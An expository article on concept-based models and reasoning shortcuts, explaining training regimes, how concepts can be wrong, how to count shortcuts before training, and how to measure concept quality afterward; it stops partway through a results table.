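# Concept-based models: checking whether learned concepts are right, and what wrong ones do to transfer, intervention and explanation

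## How concept-based models work and how a concept can be wrong

A concept-based model is a classifier that first predicts named, human-understandable properties of its input, called concepts, and then uses them to predict its answer, called the label. A model that grades knee X-rays might first estimate whether the image shows bone spurs and how narrow the joint space is, and then compute the severity of the arthritis from these estimates. An ordinary neural network predicts severity directly from the pixels, so a doctor has no intermediate estimates to read or dispute.

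The first part, the concept extractor, is nearly always a neural network and maps the input to concept values. The second part, the label predictor, maps concept values to a label. It is usually simple enough for a person to read, for example a single layer of weights or a hand-written logical rule. If $x$ is the input, $g$ the extractor and $f$ the label predictor, the model's prediction is $f(g(x))$. (Papers do not agree on the letters, and several use $f$ and $g$ the other way round.)

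Face and animal recognition systems already used this design in 2009, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They resized one layer of a standard image network to have one unit per concept, then trained those units to match human annotations. They called the result a concept bottleneck model (CBM) because the label predictor receives only the predicted concepts.

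Much of the evidence on these models comes from two image collections. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes as its concepts, describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. They gave every bird of a species the same majority-vote values to remove noise in the annotations. MNIST is a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Researchers combine these images into reasoning tasks such as adding two digits.

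### Three ways to train the two parts

The original way of training a CBM requires examples with both a label and the true concept values. The concept annotations are called concept supervision. Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes.

In independent training, the extractor learns to predict concepts from images, the label predictor learns to predict labels from the *true* concepts, and the two meet only afterwards. The label predictor therefore receives noisier values in use than it did in training. Sequential training removes that mismatch: the extractor comes first, and the label predictor then learns from the extractor's output, so it can adapt to typical errors. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

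$$\sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

Here $i$ runs over training examples and $j$ over concepts. The first term penalises wrong labels $y$, the second penalises wrong concepts $c$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on concept supervision. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the annotations stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training. For values in between, the label loss also trains the extractor, which can move a concept's value away from its annotation where that improves label prediction.

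This freedom improves accuracy. On CUB, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test photographs, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential one. An ordinary network misclassified 17.5%. Joint training did not seem to make the concept predictions less accurate, since the joint model got 3.1% of concept values wrong and the other two got 3.4% wrong.

With a small $\lambda$, however, a joint model can predict labels accurately while getting the concepts wrong, so label accuracy alone may not reveal the problem. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained joint models on synthetic images of coloured shapes with ten binary concepts. At $\lambda = 1$, all the predicted labels were correct and the predicted concepts agreed with the annotations 98.5% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.01$, 99.6%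 of the labels were still correct, but agreement on the concepts fell to 51.6%, about what coin flips would give.

Koh and colleagues also used a weight of 0.01 on CUB and learned good concepts, so that value doesn't by itself indicate a problem. Their loss adds up the errors of all 112 concepts, whereas the loss in *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) divides that sum by the number of concepts. A weight of 0.01 in the first formula equals 1.12 in the second, so a value of $\lambda$ is hard to interpret without its formula.

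The regimes also differ in the label predictor's input. In independent training, the label predictor learns from clean zeros and ones. In the sequential and joint bird classifiers, it receives logits, the real-valued scores from which the model computes each concept's probability. These can carry more information than whether a concept is present.

### Variants for missing concepts and missing annotations

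The original method assumes that the concepts are enough to determine the label and that someone has annotated them. Both assumptions often fail, and each of the main variants is designed to work without one of them.

If the true concept values do not determine the label, the concept set is incomplete, and a strict bottleneck must lose accuracy. Hybrid models add a residual pathway, an unnamed channel that carries further information from the input to the label predictor. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) treats the plain CBM as the special case in which this channel has size zero. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) show how much accuracy this can recover. They take a trained network, use 50 pairs of images with and without each concept to find a direction for it in the network's internal representation, and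 fit a sparse linear label predictor on those directions. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 object classes, this predictor reached 52.0% accuracy with 170 concepts, compared with 70.1% for the original network. Adding a second predictor that uses the whole internal representation raised accuracy to 68.0%.

With a side channel, the named concepts account for only part of the computation. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes this as reduced faithfulness to the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that nobody can cleanly change a single concept in such a model, because the side channel may carry information about the same concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reduce the problem a little by fitting the residual part last, with the concept part frozen, so a user can drop the residual and see how well the concepts perform alone.

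Concept embedding models (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, *Concept Embedding Models*, 2022) keep the bottleneck but represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. For every concept $i$, the network computes two vectors from the input, $c_i^+$ for "present" and $c_i^-$ for "absent", and uses them to estimate the probability $p_i$ that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture $p_i c_i^+ + (1-p_i)\,c_i^-$. Training uses the joint loss. To correct a concept, a person sets $p_i$ to 1 or 0, so the label predictor receives only the matching vector. That vector still depends on the image, so even a corrected concept can pass on information about the image beyond whether the concept is present.

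Other variants replace human annotations with the output of a vision-language model. CLIP, for example, maps images and text into a shared space and can score how well an image fits a phrase like "the object is round". *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares several such designs. Label-free CBMs train an extractor to reproduce CLIP's scores, Language-in-a-Bottle feeds the scores directly to the label predictor, and VLG-CBM uses the model Grounding DINO to obtain yes-or-no annotations and boxes that locate the concept in the image. A language model often writes the list of concepts too.

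These designs take little effort to build, but their concepts are only as good as their source. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that CLIP is less reliable on specialised concepts, such as the "blue whitish veil" that helps dermatologists recognise melanoma. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), which introduced one of these designs, recommends methods that use human concept annotations when a specialised dataset, such as a medical one, already has them.

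### Neuro-symbolic predictors and the driving rule

Neuro-symbolic predictors usually train the extractor on labels, without concept annotations. Their label predictor applies logical rules, typically written by a person in advance.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives a driving example, simplified from a task on real dashcam images. A car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and may otherwise go. Each scene is a pair (red, pedestrian), so (1, 0) is a red light with no pedestrian. The only labels are "stop" and "go".

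The best-known system of this kind is DeepProbLog, a programming language that Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, built by attaching neural networks to probabilistic logic. Its extractor gives a probability to every combination of concept values. The probability of a label is then the sum of the probabilities of all combinations that the rule maps to that label:

$$p(y \mid x) \;=\; \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the rule maps } c \text{ to } y\big]\; p(c \mid x)$$

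Suppose the extractor puts the chance of a red light at 0.9 and of a pedestrian at 0.2, independently of each other. Then (1, 0) has probability 0.72, (1, 1) has 0.18 and (0, 1) has 0.02. The rule maps all three to "stop", so the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.92, and "go" gets the remaining 0.08. Training adjusts the extractor by gradient descent until the correct labels have high probability. (With $k$ yes-or-no concepts the sum has $2^k$ terms; DeepProbLog compiles the rule into a more compact form to keep this manageable.)

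Manhaeve and colleagues demonstrated the method on MNIST addition. The training data were pairs of digit images labelled only with the sum of the two digits. The extractor had to learn to recognise the digits as a by-product of getting the sums right, and the hope was that it could then be used in any other task that involves digits.

Other neuro-symbolic predictors turn the rule into a penalty during training, relax it into fuzzy logic, or work backwards from the label to plausible concept values. They differ in speed and guarantees, but according to Marconato and colleagues, their labels all follow the rule once the extractor is certain of its concepts.

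Only the total for the correct label enters the training loss. In a scene where the car must stop, an extractor reaches the maximum total whether it is certain of (1, 0), of (0, 1) or of (1, 1), regardless of what is on the road.

### Two extractors that always give the right decision

Two faulty extractors illustrate this problem. The "merge" extractor reports a red light whenever a red light or a pedestrian is present, and never reports a pedestrian. The "swap" extractor reports a red light as a pedestrian and a pedestrian as a red light.

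| True scene (red, pedestrian) | Merge reports | Swap reports | Decision in all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | go |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | stop |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | stop |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | stop |

Both fit the training labels perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not tell either of them apart from a correct extractor. Such a solution is called a reasoning shortcut: the labels are right under the given rule, but the concepts lack their intended meaning, the property that their names promise. (For a given rule and training set one can even count the faulty extractors before training anything.)

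The Merge shortcut loses information, because it maps three different scenes to (1, 0) and nobody can tell from the output which one the camera recorded. This is an instance of concept collapse. The Swap shortcut keeps all the information, so someone who noticed the exchange could repair it by switching two names.

Swap counts as an error only if the concepts have names. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study models that learn unnamed concepts together with their own label predictor. They accept any reordering of the concepts, and any reversible recoding of each one, provided the label predictor undoes it. Swap would meet this standard because "red light or pedestrian" has the same value in either order. But once a person has written a rule about a variable called "red light", an extractor that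 sets this variable for pedestrians has the concept wrong.

Bortolotti and colleagues also give a starker example of collapse, in which the task is to say whether the sum of two MNIST digits is odd. An extractor that reports 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one leads to the right label every time, even though it reduces ten digits to two values. If the label predictor is also learned, the extractor and the predictor can go wrong together, which is called a joint reasoning shortcut. In their example, the training pairs include every mix of odd and even except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit these data perfectly by extracting the two parities and subtracting the second from the first, but it then fails on exactly the pairs missing from training.

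### Four ways a concept can be wrong

Merges and swaps are one of four kinds of fault, which are worth distinguishing because they have different signs and need different tests.

The mildest way a concept can be wrong is an occasional misprediction. The concept means what it should, but the extractor sometimes misjudges it, for example by missing a pedestrian in fog. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez describe a photograph of a Groove-billed Ani, an all-dark bird, on which five extractors trained the same way gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model then named the wrong species, another dark bird. Errors like this lower concept accuracy, the share of concept values that match the annotations, and a person can correct them one at a time.

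A concept with the wrong meaning causes systematic rather than occasional errors. Merge confuses pedestrians with red lights every time, following a consistent rule, and correcting a single image doesn't change that rule. Concept annotations would expose the fault, but neuro-symbolic predictors usually lack them.

The third fault is leakage, where a concept's representation carries information beyond the concept's true value. It can go unnoticed even when annotations are available. Suppose an extractor reports "red light" with probability 0.90 when there is only a red light, and 0.99 when there is also a pedestrian. Rounded to yes or no, the concept is correct in both scenes, but a label predictor trained alongside the extractor can use the difference to detect the pedestrian. Debole and colleagues' 2025 paper illustrates leakage with photographs of celebrities, where a model that has to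 recognise men encodes the name of a basketball team in the value of the concept "young". That paper lists leaky, entangled and impure concepts as separate problems. An entangled concept encodes unwanted information about other concepts, and an impure one encodes correlations that the true concepts do not have. All three count as leakage under the definition used here. Logits and concept embeddings can carry a lot of this extra information, and joint training with a small $\lambda$ encourages the extractor to include it.

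Finally, a concept can have the right value for the wrong reason. An extractor might detect red lights by the brake lights of the cars waiting ahead. As long as the two occur together, every value is correct and need not carry any extra information, but the extractor will miss a red light at an empty junction. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez point out that this can happen even when an extractor learns from true concept values. If "wings" always appear against a blue background in the training images, the extractor may rely on the background. A test set drawn from the same source won't reveal the problem, because it contains the same coincidence.

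Koh and colleagues pasted each CUB species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. Their models got about 7% of concept values wrong, roughly double the error on the ordinary photographs. This increase would be expected if the extractors relied partly on the background, although the pasted images may simply be harder.

### Three uses that depend on the concepts

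Someone who wants only stop-or-go decisions on roads like those in the training data could accept merge or swap, but both are harder to reconcile with the reasons for building a concept-based model.

A concept extractor can be taken out of its model and reused under a different rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine an emergency vehicle that may drive through a red light as long as no pedestrian is on the road. Under this new rule, the extractor must distinguish red lights from pedestrians, which the old rule never tested.

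Another is intervention, in which a person replaces a predicted concept value with one they choose and the model recomputes the label. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can set that concept to "absent" and get a new grade. The radiologist is changing only a number inside the model, not the patient's knee, and is assuming that the number represents bone spurs.

The last is explanation, where the model lists the concepts that led to its decision and the reader takes their names at face value. If the car uses merge, a passenger who asks why it braked for a child on an empty street will be told that there was a red light.

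## Before training: can the labels determine the concepts?

The rule and the list of scenes in the training data are enough to show, without training a model, that the driving task admits Merge and Swap. Every other faulty extractor can be found the same way, by hand if the task is small.

### Counting the maps that fit

Marconato and colleagues describe an extractor by how it maps true concept values to its output, leaving out the pixels. They average the output over all images whose true values are $c$ and call the result $\alpha(c)$. A correct extractor gives the identity map, $\alpha(c) = c$, whereas Merge has $\alpha(0,1) = (1,0)$. The map is deterministic if the extractor reports one combination, with certainty, for all images with the same true values. There are finitely many deterministic maps, so we can count those that fit the labels.

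Write $f^*$ for the rule. The number of deterministic reasoning shortcuts is then

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big[\, f^*(\alpha(c)) = f^*(c)\ \text{ for every } c \text{ in the training data} \,\big] \;-\; 1$$

The sum runs over all deterministic maps that the extractor can learn. Each map that reproduces every training label adds one, and the final $-1$ removes the correct map. The formula assumes that each image shows its concept values unambiguously and that these values determine the label.

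The driving task has four scenes, and an extractor could report each of them as any of four combinations, which makes $4^4 = 256$ maps. Only (0, 0) leads to "go", so the extractor must report (0, 0) as itself. The other three combinations, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), all lead to "stop", so the extractor can report each of these scenes as any of the three combinations without changing a label. That gives $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ maps that fit the labels. One is correct, and the other 26 are shortcuts, including Merge and Swap. Another shortcut reports both a red light and a pedestrian whenever either is present.

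This count assumes that all four scenes occur in training. If a red light and a pedestrian never appear together, no label constrains the extractor's output for (1, 1), so $3 \times 3 \times 4 = 36$ maps fit the labels.

A label shared by $M$ combinations multiplies the number of fitting maps by $M^M$ if the data cover all $M$ combinations. Suppose "go" also requires a green light, so that one of eight combinations means "go" and seven mean "stop". The number of fitting maps then rises from 27 to $7^7 = 823{,}543$.

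Switching to a different neuro-symbolic system doesn't lower the count, because every system has the same deterministic shortcuts as long as its predicted labels follow the rule whenever the extractor is certain of its concepts. Shortcuts can also be uncertain. For example, an extractor might split its probability evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in every "stop" scene. For predictors based on probabilistic logic, such as DeepProbLog, every uncertain shortcut is a mixture of deterministic ones, so a count of zero rules out both kinds.

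### What changes when the extractor reads one digit at a time

All of these counts are for an extractor that takes the whole scene as input. In digit tasks, the usual design applies one network to each image separately, so there are far fewer maps it could learn.

Suppose first that the network sees two images at once, each showing a 0 or a 1. If the label is the AND of the two digits (1 only when both are 1), three pairs share the label 0, so 27 maps fit, as for the driving rule. If the label is their XOR (1 when the digits differ), two pairs share each label, so $2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$ maps fit.

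Now let a single network read each image by itself. It has only four possible maps:

| Reports 0 as | Reports 1 as | Fits AND | Fits XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | no | no |

The negated reader in the second row fails under AND because it turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), which changes the label. It passes under XOR because two digits differ exactly when their opposites do. So AND drops from 26 shortcuts to none, while XOR, which started with fewer, keeps one.

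The driving rule would become safe in the same way if one network saw only the traffic light and another saw only the road. A scene with neither hazard would force both networks to output "absent", and a scene with one hazard would force the network responsible for it to output "present". But a dashcam photograph isn't already split this way, and isolating the traffic light is part of the concept extractor's job.

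Even if a model reads each digit separately, a vague label may not determine the concepts. Suppose the digits run from 0 to 4 and the label says whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. A shared reader fits all the labels if it maps even digits to even values and odd digits to odd values. Each of the three even digits then has three options and each of the two odd digits has two, which gives $3^3 \times 2^2 = 108$ maps. The reader also fits if it reverses every parity, because two reversals cancel in the sum, and this adds $2^3 \times 3^2 = 72$ maps. Of the 180 maps that fit, one is correct and the other 179 are shortcuts. Only 12 of the 180 give the five digits five different values. The rest give at least two digits the same value, which is called concept collapse.

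If the label is the sum itself and the data contain all pairs, the count falls to zero. The pair (3, 3) sums to 6, so a reader that must give both images the same value must report 3 for each. Every other digit is also paired with itself, which fixes its value in the same way.

### Four causes

Each part of the formula corresponds to something a designer can change, so Marconato and colleagues name four causes of reasoning shortcuts: the rule, the coverage of the training data, the training objective and the class of learnable extractors.

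For the rule, they compare OR with the formula $2c_1 + c_2$ on the same two yes-or-no concepts. The formula gives each of the four combinations of concept values a different label, so only the correct map fits the labels.

Coverage matters even when the rule is good. Their example is a training set for addition that contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A shared reader that can output any digit from 0 to 9 has ten ways to satisfy the first sum and six ways to satisfy the second, so 60 maps fit. One of them reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 links the two sums and leaves only six maps. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 as well leaves only the correct one. The new combinations of digits removed the shortcuts, which more images of 4 + 5 would not have done.

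The training objective determines which maps fit. If the model must also reconstruct the image from its concepts, Merge no longer reaches the lowest loss, because the model cannot recover three different scenes from (1, 0). In the driving task, this would leave the six maps that keep all four scenes distinct. Swap is one of them, so reconstruction alone would not ensure that the names are right.

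The digit examples differ in the class of learnable extractors. The effect of that class depends on the rule, as AND and XOR show, so a designer has to do the count for the extractor class and the rule together.

### When the label predictor is learned too

When the rule is fixed, training only has to learn the concept extractor. If training also has to learn the label predictor $f$, a faulty extractor no longer needs to satisfy $f^*$, because $f$ can adapt to it.

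The concepts then have no names in advance, which is why Bortolotti and colleagues accept any reordering and recoding that the label predictor undoes. Formally, there must be a reordering $P$ of the concepts, and a reversible relabelling $\psi$ of each concept's values, such that

$$\alpha(c) = \psi(P(c)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(c) = f^*\big(P^{-1}(\psi^{-1}(c))\big)$$

For instance, an extractor that negates both binary digits has the intended meaning if the label predictor for AND outputs 1 when both *reported* digits are 0. The relabelling must treat each concept separately. An extractor that encodes four driving scenes in a scrambled order across two concepts fails the definition even if it loses no information, because no single output then represents the red light.

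A joint reasoning shortcut is any pair of extractor and label predictor that fits the data perfectly without meeting this definition. Counting them works as before, except that the sum runs over pairs and one subtracts all the pairs with the intended meaning:

$$\sum_{(\alpha, f)} \mathbb{1}\big[\, f(\alpha(c)) = f^*(c)\ \text{ for every } c \text{ in the training data} \,\big] \;-\; \#\{\text{pairs with the intended meaning}\}$$

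In the parity task, learning the predictor along with the reader allows many more solutions to fit the data. With digits 0 to 4 and a shared reader, the predictor is a table with 25 entries, one for each pair of reported values. The reader can assign any values to the digits as long as no even digit shares a value with an odd one. If it uses only two values, the data fix four entries of the table and leave 21 free, so $2^{21}$ tables fit the data with that reader. Across all readers, 57,917,560 reader-table pairs fit, but only 120 have the intended meaning, because the reader must give each of the five digits its own value and there are $5! = 120$ ways to do so.

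This total is inflated because most of the pairs differ only in table entries that the model never uses. Joint counts depend heavily on counting conventions like this one. The February 2025 preprint by Bortolotti and colleagues gives 64 ordinary and about 100,000 joint shortcuts for digits "in the range [0,4]", but neither figure fits five digits and a shared reader. They may have counted four digits, 0 to 3, and let the extractor also report the pair in reverse order, which would give 64 fitting maps and 110,592 joint shortcuts.

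Joint shortcuts can also arise when the concepts are perfect. If the training data contain no pair in which an even digit precedes an odd one, they leave six entries of the table undetermined. Even if the model reads every digit correctly, 64 different tables fit the data, and only one of them is right.

### The identifiability theorem and its assumptions

The main result of Bortolotti and colleagues is that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits the data as well as possible has the intended meaning, including models whose concepts are uncertain. Addition meets this condition when the data include every pair of digits. If the reader gave 3 and 4 the same value, the predictor could not get both 3 + 1 and 4 + 1 right. The reader must therefore keep all ten digits apart, and the data then fix every entry of the table.

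Two of the theorem's three assumptions are that the input determines the true concept values and that those values determine the label. The first excludes cases such as a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. The second rules out noisy labels and incomplete concept sets, and therefore many of the tasks for which people add a residual pathway.

The remaining assumption, extremality, limits how confident the label predictor can be when the concepts are uncertain. In the strict form that Marconato and colleagues give, when an extractor divides its probability between two combinations that lead to different labels, the most likely label must get a lower probability than it could if the extractor were certain of one combination. Probabilistic logic satisfies this. If the extractor gives the digit pair (0, 1) a probability of 0.6 and (0, 2) a probability of 0.4, the sum 1 gets a probability of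 0.6. If it were certain of either pair, that pair's sum would get a probability of 1.

A predictor that first rounds to the most likely concepts and then applies the rule breaks this assumption, because its label is as certain when a concept's probability is 0.6 as when it is 1. A flexible network that takes the probabilities as input might also break it, by learning to map the value 0.6 to a label. Bortolotti and colleagues note that extremality does not hold for every concept-based model, though it holds for most of the architectures they tested. Where it does not hold, a count of zero does not guarantee that the labels determine the concepts.

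### How many examples it takes

The theorem describes a perfect fit to unlimited data. Marconato and colleagues review two results from learning theory on what happens with a finite training set and a few wrong labels.

Yang and colleagues (2024) measure how much a rule reveals by the average number of concept combinations that a label excludes. In the driving task, "go" excludes three of the four combinations and "stop" excludes one, so if both are equally common the average is 2 out of a possible 3. If a task's average is below the maximum and the extractor can learn any map, some extractor has no label loss and an unlimited concept loss. Swap is an example, because the concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true values, and Swap gives them a probability of zero for a lone red light.

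Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) obtained a more hopeful result for tasks in which one network reads $k$ images separately. Their test uses only inputs whose $k$ images all have the same concept value, and a task passes if different values always give different labels. AND passes because (0, 0) gives 0 and (1, 1) gives 1, and addition also passes. XOR and the parity of a sum fail because the label is the same for every pair of equal values.

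If a task passes the test, the concept error is at most on the order of the $k$-th root of the label error when the label error is small. For pairs of images ($k=2$), cutting the label error to a hundredth therefore cuts the bound on the concept error only to a tenth. The number of training examples that guarantees a concept error below $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^k$, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies that number by about four for pairs and eight for triples. If a task fails the test, a model can get every label right with every concept wrong, as the negated reader for XOR does.

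This works only if the doubles appear in the data. The training set with only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 still has 59 shortcuts, even though its rule passes.

### Shortcuts as extra solutions to a puzzle

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the problem as a puzzle like sudoku. The value the model assigns to each symbol is an unknown, and each training label constrains the unknowns. The intended assignment is one solution, and any other solution is a shortcut.

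They trace the extra solutions to symmetry. In one of their examples, four symbols stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the only constraints from the data are that the symbols for 0 and 3 add up to 3, as do those for 1 and 2. Eight assignments that use each value once satisfy both constraints, because swapping the values within either pair, or swapping the two pairs, leaves the sums unchanged.

This suggests a quick test, which is to exchange two values in the intended assignment and check whether all constraints still hold. If they hold for any exchange, the task fails the test and has a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues prove that every shortcut-free task passes, but they also show that some tasks with shortcuts pass too. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each symbol must be one more than the previous one, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Exchanging any two values breaks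 a constraint, so the task passes. But moving all three values one or two steps round the circle breaks none, so (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also fit.

When several solutions remain, some symbols need concept labels. With $r$ possible values and $s$ shortcuts, it takes at least $\log_r(s+1)$ labels to single out the intended solution. Labelling every symbol on which the solutions disagree is always enough. The four-symbol example needs two labels. Labelling the first symbol as 0 leaves two solutions, and labelling the second decides between them.

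The theory covers only assignments that use each value once, so it leaves out collapse. In the benchmark task MNIST-Half, the digits 0 to 4 appear in the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Only one assignment satisfies these sums if all five values must differ. Without that requirement there are also two shortcuts, one of which reports both 2 and 4 as 3. An ordinary neural network doesn't have to use every value, so the count without the requirement is the relevant one for most models.

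### Counting by computer

With $k$ yes-or-no concepts there are $2^k$ combinations and $(2^k)^{2^k}$ maps, which gives about 17 million maps for three concepts and $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for four. Takemura and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on all tasks, although many individual tasks are easy.

Two kinds of tool exist. One is countrss, a program that Marconato and colleagues describe. It translates the task into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the maps that fit, and estimates their number with a statistical guarantee. To keep the formula manageable, it assumes that each predicted concept depends on a single true one. Merge violates this assumption because its "red light" also depends on pedestrians. A low estimate is therefore reassuring only if the architecture keeps the concepts separate.

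Takemura and colleagues instead rule out the intended assignment and have a logic solver search for another. If the solver finds none, the task has no shortcuts. They ran this procedure on eight benchmark tasks, listing up to 10,000 solutions for each, and every run took less than a second. It found one shortcut for XOR, which agrees with the table above. On MNIST-EvenOdd, which uses all ten digits, it found 35 shortcuts, only one of which kept the digits distinct.

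Both driving benchmarks reached the limit of 10,000. However, for these and the other tasks without digits, the authors used two to eight invented samples instead of the training set. Those few samples are far from enough to determine the concepts, but the real datasets may leave fewer shortcuts, because more data can only remove solutions.

### What a count cannot predict

A positive count shows that training can end in a shortcut, but gives little indication of how likely this is. If one map in 27 is correct, the chance of learning it isn't necessarily 1 in 27, because training doesn't pick a map at random. Marconato and colleagues point out that a model may learn the intended concepts even where shortcuts exist. But Bortolotti and colleagues argue that networks tend towards simple solutions, which on the parity task would favour a reader with two values over one that tells every digit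 apart. The concepts they measured after training were indeed poor.

The count also gives every shortcut the same weight. Of the 26 in the driving task, six get a single scene wrong and eight get all three "stop" scenes wrong. Two of the six go wrong only when a red light and a pedestrian appear together, which may be rare on the road. Finding out which shortcut a particular model has learned requires comparing its concepts with the true ones.

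## After training: do the concepts mean what their names say?

The comparison needs a sample of images that were not used in training, with true concept values labeled by people. A few hundred images may be enough, depending on how rare the important concepts are. If pedestrians appear in 2% of dashcam images, a random sample of 500 contains about ten images with pedestrians, and each one the model misses lowers the measured detection rate by about ten percentage points. The sample also needs scenes with both a red light and a pedestrian, because two of the driving shortcuts look correct without such scenes.

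### Matching unnamed concepts to annotations

If the concepts have names, each output can be compared with the annotation of the same name. A model that learned its own concepts has only numbered outputs, so someone has to work out which true concept each one stands for. Bortolotti and colleagues compute the correlation between every true concept and every learned one, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.

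Suppose a driving model has two unnamed outputs with these correlations:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrian | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The algorithm pairs "red light" with output 2 and "pedestrian" with output 1, because the correlations for that pairing add up to 1.3. Starting from the highest single correlation would produce the opposite pairing, with a total of 0.9. For a concept with many values, such as a digit, the same procedure matches learned values to true ones, and it might show that a learned value of 7 stands for the digit 3.

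Concepts that already have names should skip this matching step, because it would give the Swap extractor a perfect score. Anyone checking a model with a hand-written rule has to compare its concepts by name.

Matching also makes it possible to test a learned label predictor separately, by translating the true concept values into the model's own coding, feeding them to the predictor and scoring the resulting labels.

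### Why average concept accuracy misleads

Concept accuracy overstates how well a model has learned its concepts when most concepts are absent from most images. Suppose a digit classifier has ten yes-or-no concepts, from "is a 0" to "is a 9". A model that always predicts "no" gets nine of the ten values right on every image, so its concept accuracy is 90% even though it never recognises a digit.

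The extractor that reduces each digit to its parity (0 or 1) scores 84% even though it outputs the wrong digit in 80% of images, because each mistake makes only two of the ten values wrong.

The F1 score avoids this problem by ignoring correct "no" answers. For a single concept, precision $P$ is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of true cases that it finds. The score combines them:

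$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that always predicts "no" has an F1 of 0. The parity reader finds every 0, but only a fifth of its "0" predictions are right, so its F1 for that digit is 1/3. Its F1 is also 1/3 for the digit 1 and 0 for the other eight digits, which gives an average of 0.07.

F1 can overstate how well a model detects common concepts. If a concept is present in 90% of images, a model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.95. It therefore helps to compare each concept's score with the score of a constant answer. It also matters to look at each concept's score separately, since an average can hide a useless pedestrian detector among twenty good concepts.

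### The confusion matrix and the collapse score

A confusion matrix shows what the model mistook a concept for, which a low score does not. It has one row for each true combination of concept values and one column for each predicted combination, and each cell gives the number of images. With Merge, the images in the rows for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are all in the column for (1, 0). With Swap, images with only a red light are in the column for only a pedestrian, and vice versa. With occasional mispredictions, most images are in the right column and a few are scattered over the others.

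Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks and tools for such checks. One of its measures is a collapse score:

$$\text{collapse} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}$$

Here the matrix has $m$ rows and $m$ columns, and $p$ of the columns contain at least one image. Merge outputs only (0, 0) and (1, 0), so its collapse is $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$. Swap has a collapse of zero, so the score detects merged concepts but not swapped ones.

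A column counts even if it contains only one image, so a few stray predictions can hide a merge that happens nearly every time. The choice of $m$ also matters. BDD-OIA, a real driving dataset, has 21 yes-or-no concepts and therefore about 2.1 million possible combinations, but only 4,572 test images. If $m$ included every possible combination, even a perfect extractor would have a collapse above 0.99. Counting only combinations that occur in the annotations or the predictions avoids this.

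### Accurate labels from poor concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues applied these measures to six kinds of model, training each five times without concept annotations. DeepProbLog received the correct rule, and the other five had to learn a label predictor:

- a CBM without concept supervision
- Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns a truth table and reasons with fuzzy logic
- a variant of Deep Symbolic Learning that uses probabilistic logic
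- an ensemble of several concept extractors that share one learned table
- a self-explaining network, which also has to reconstruct the image and computes new concept weights for every input

They tested all six on addition and on the parity of a sum, using all pairs of the ten digits. Every model processed the two digits separately.

| Model | Addition: label F1 | Addition: concept F1 | Parity: label F1 | Parity: concept F1 | Parity: collapse |
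|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| CBM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Probabilistic variant | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Ensemble | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
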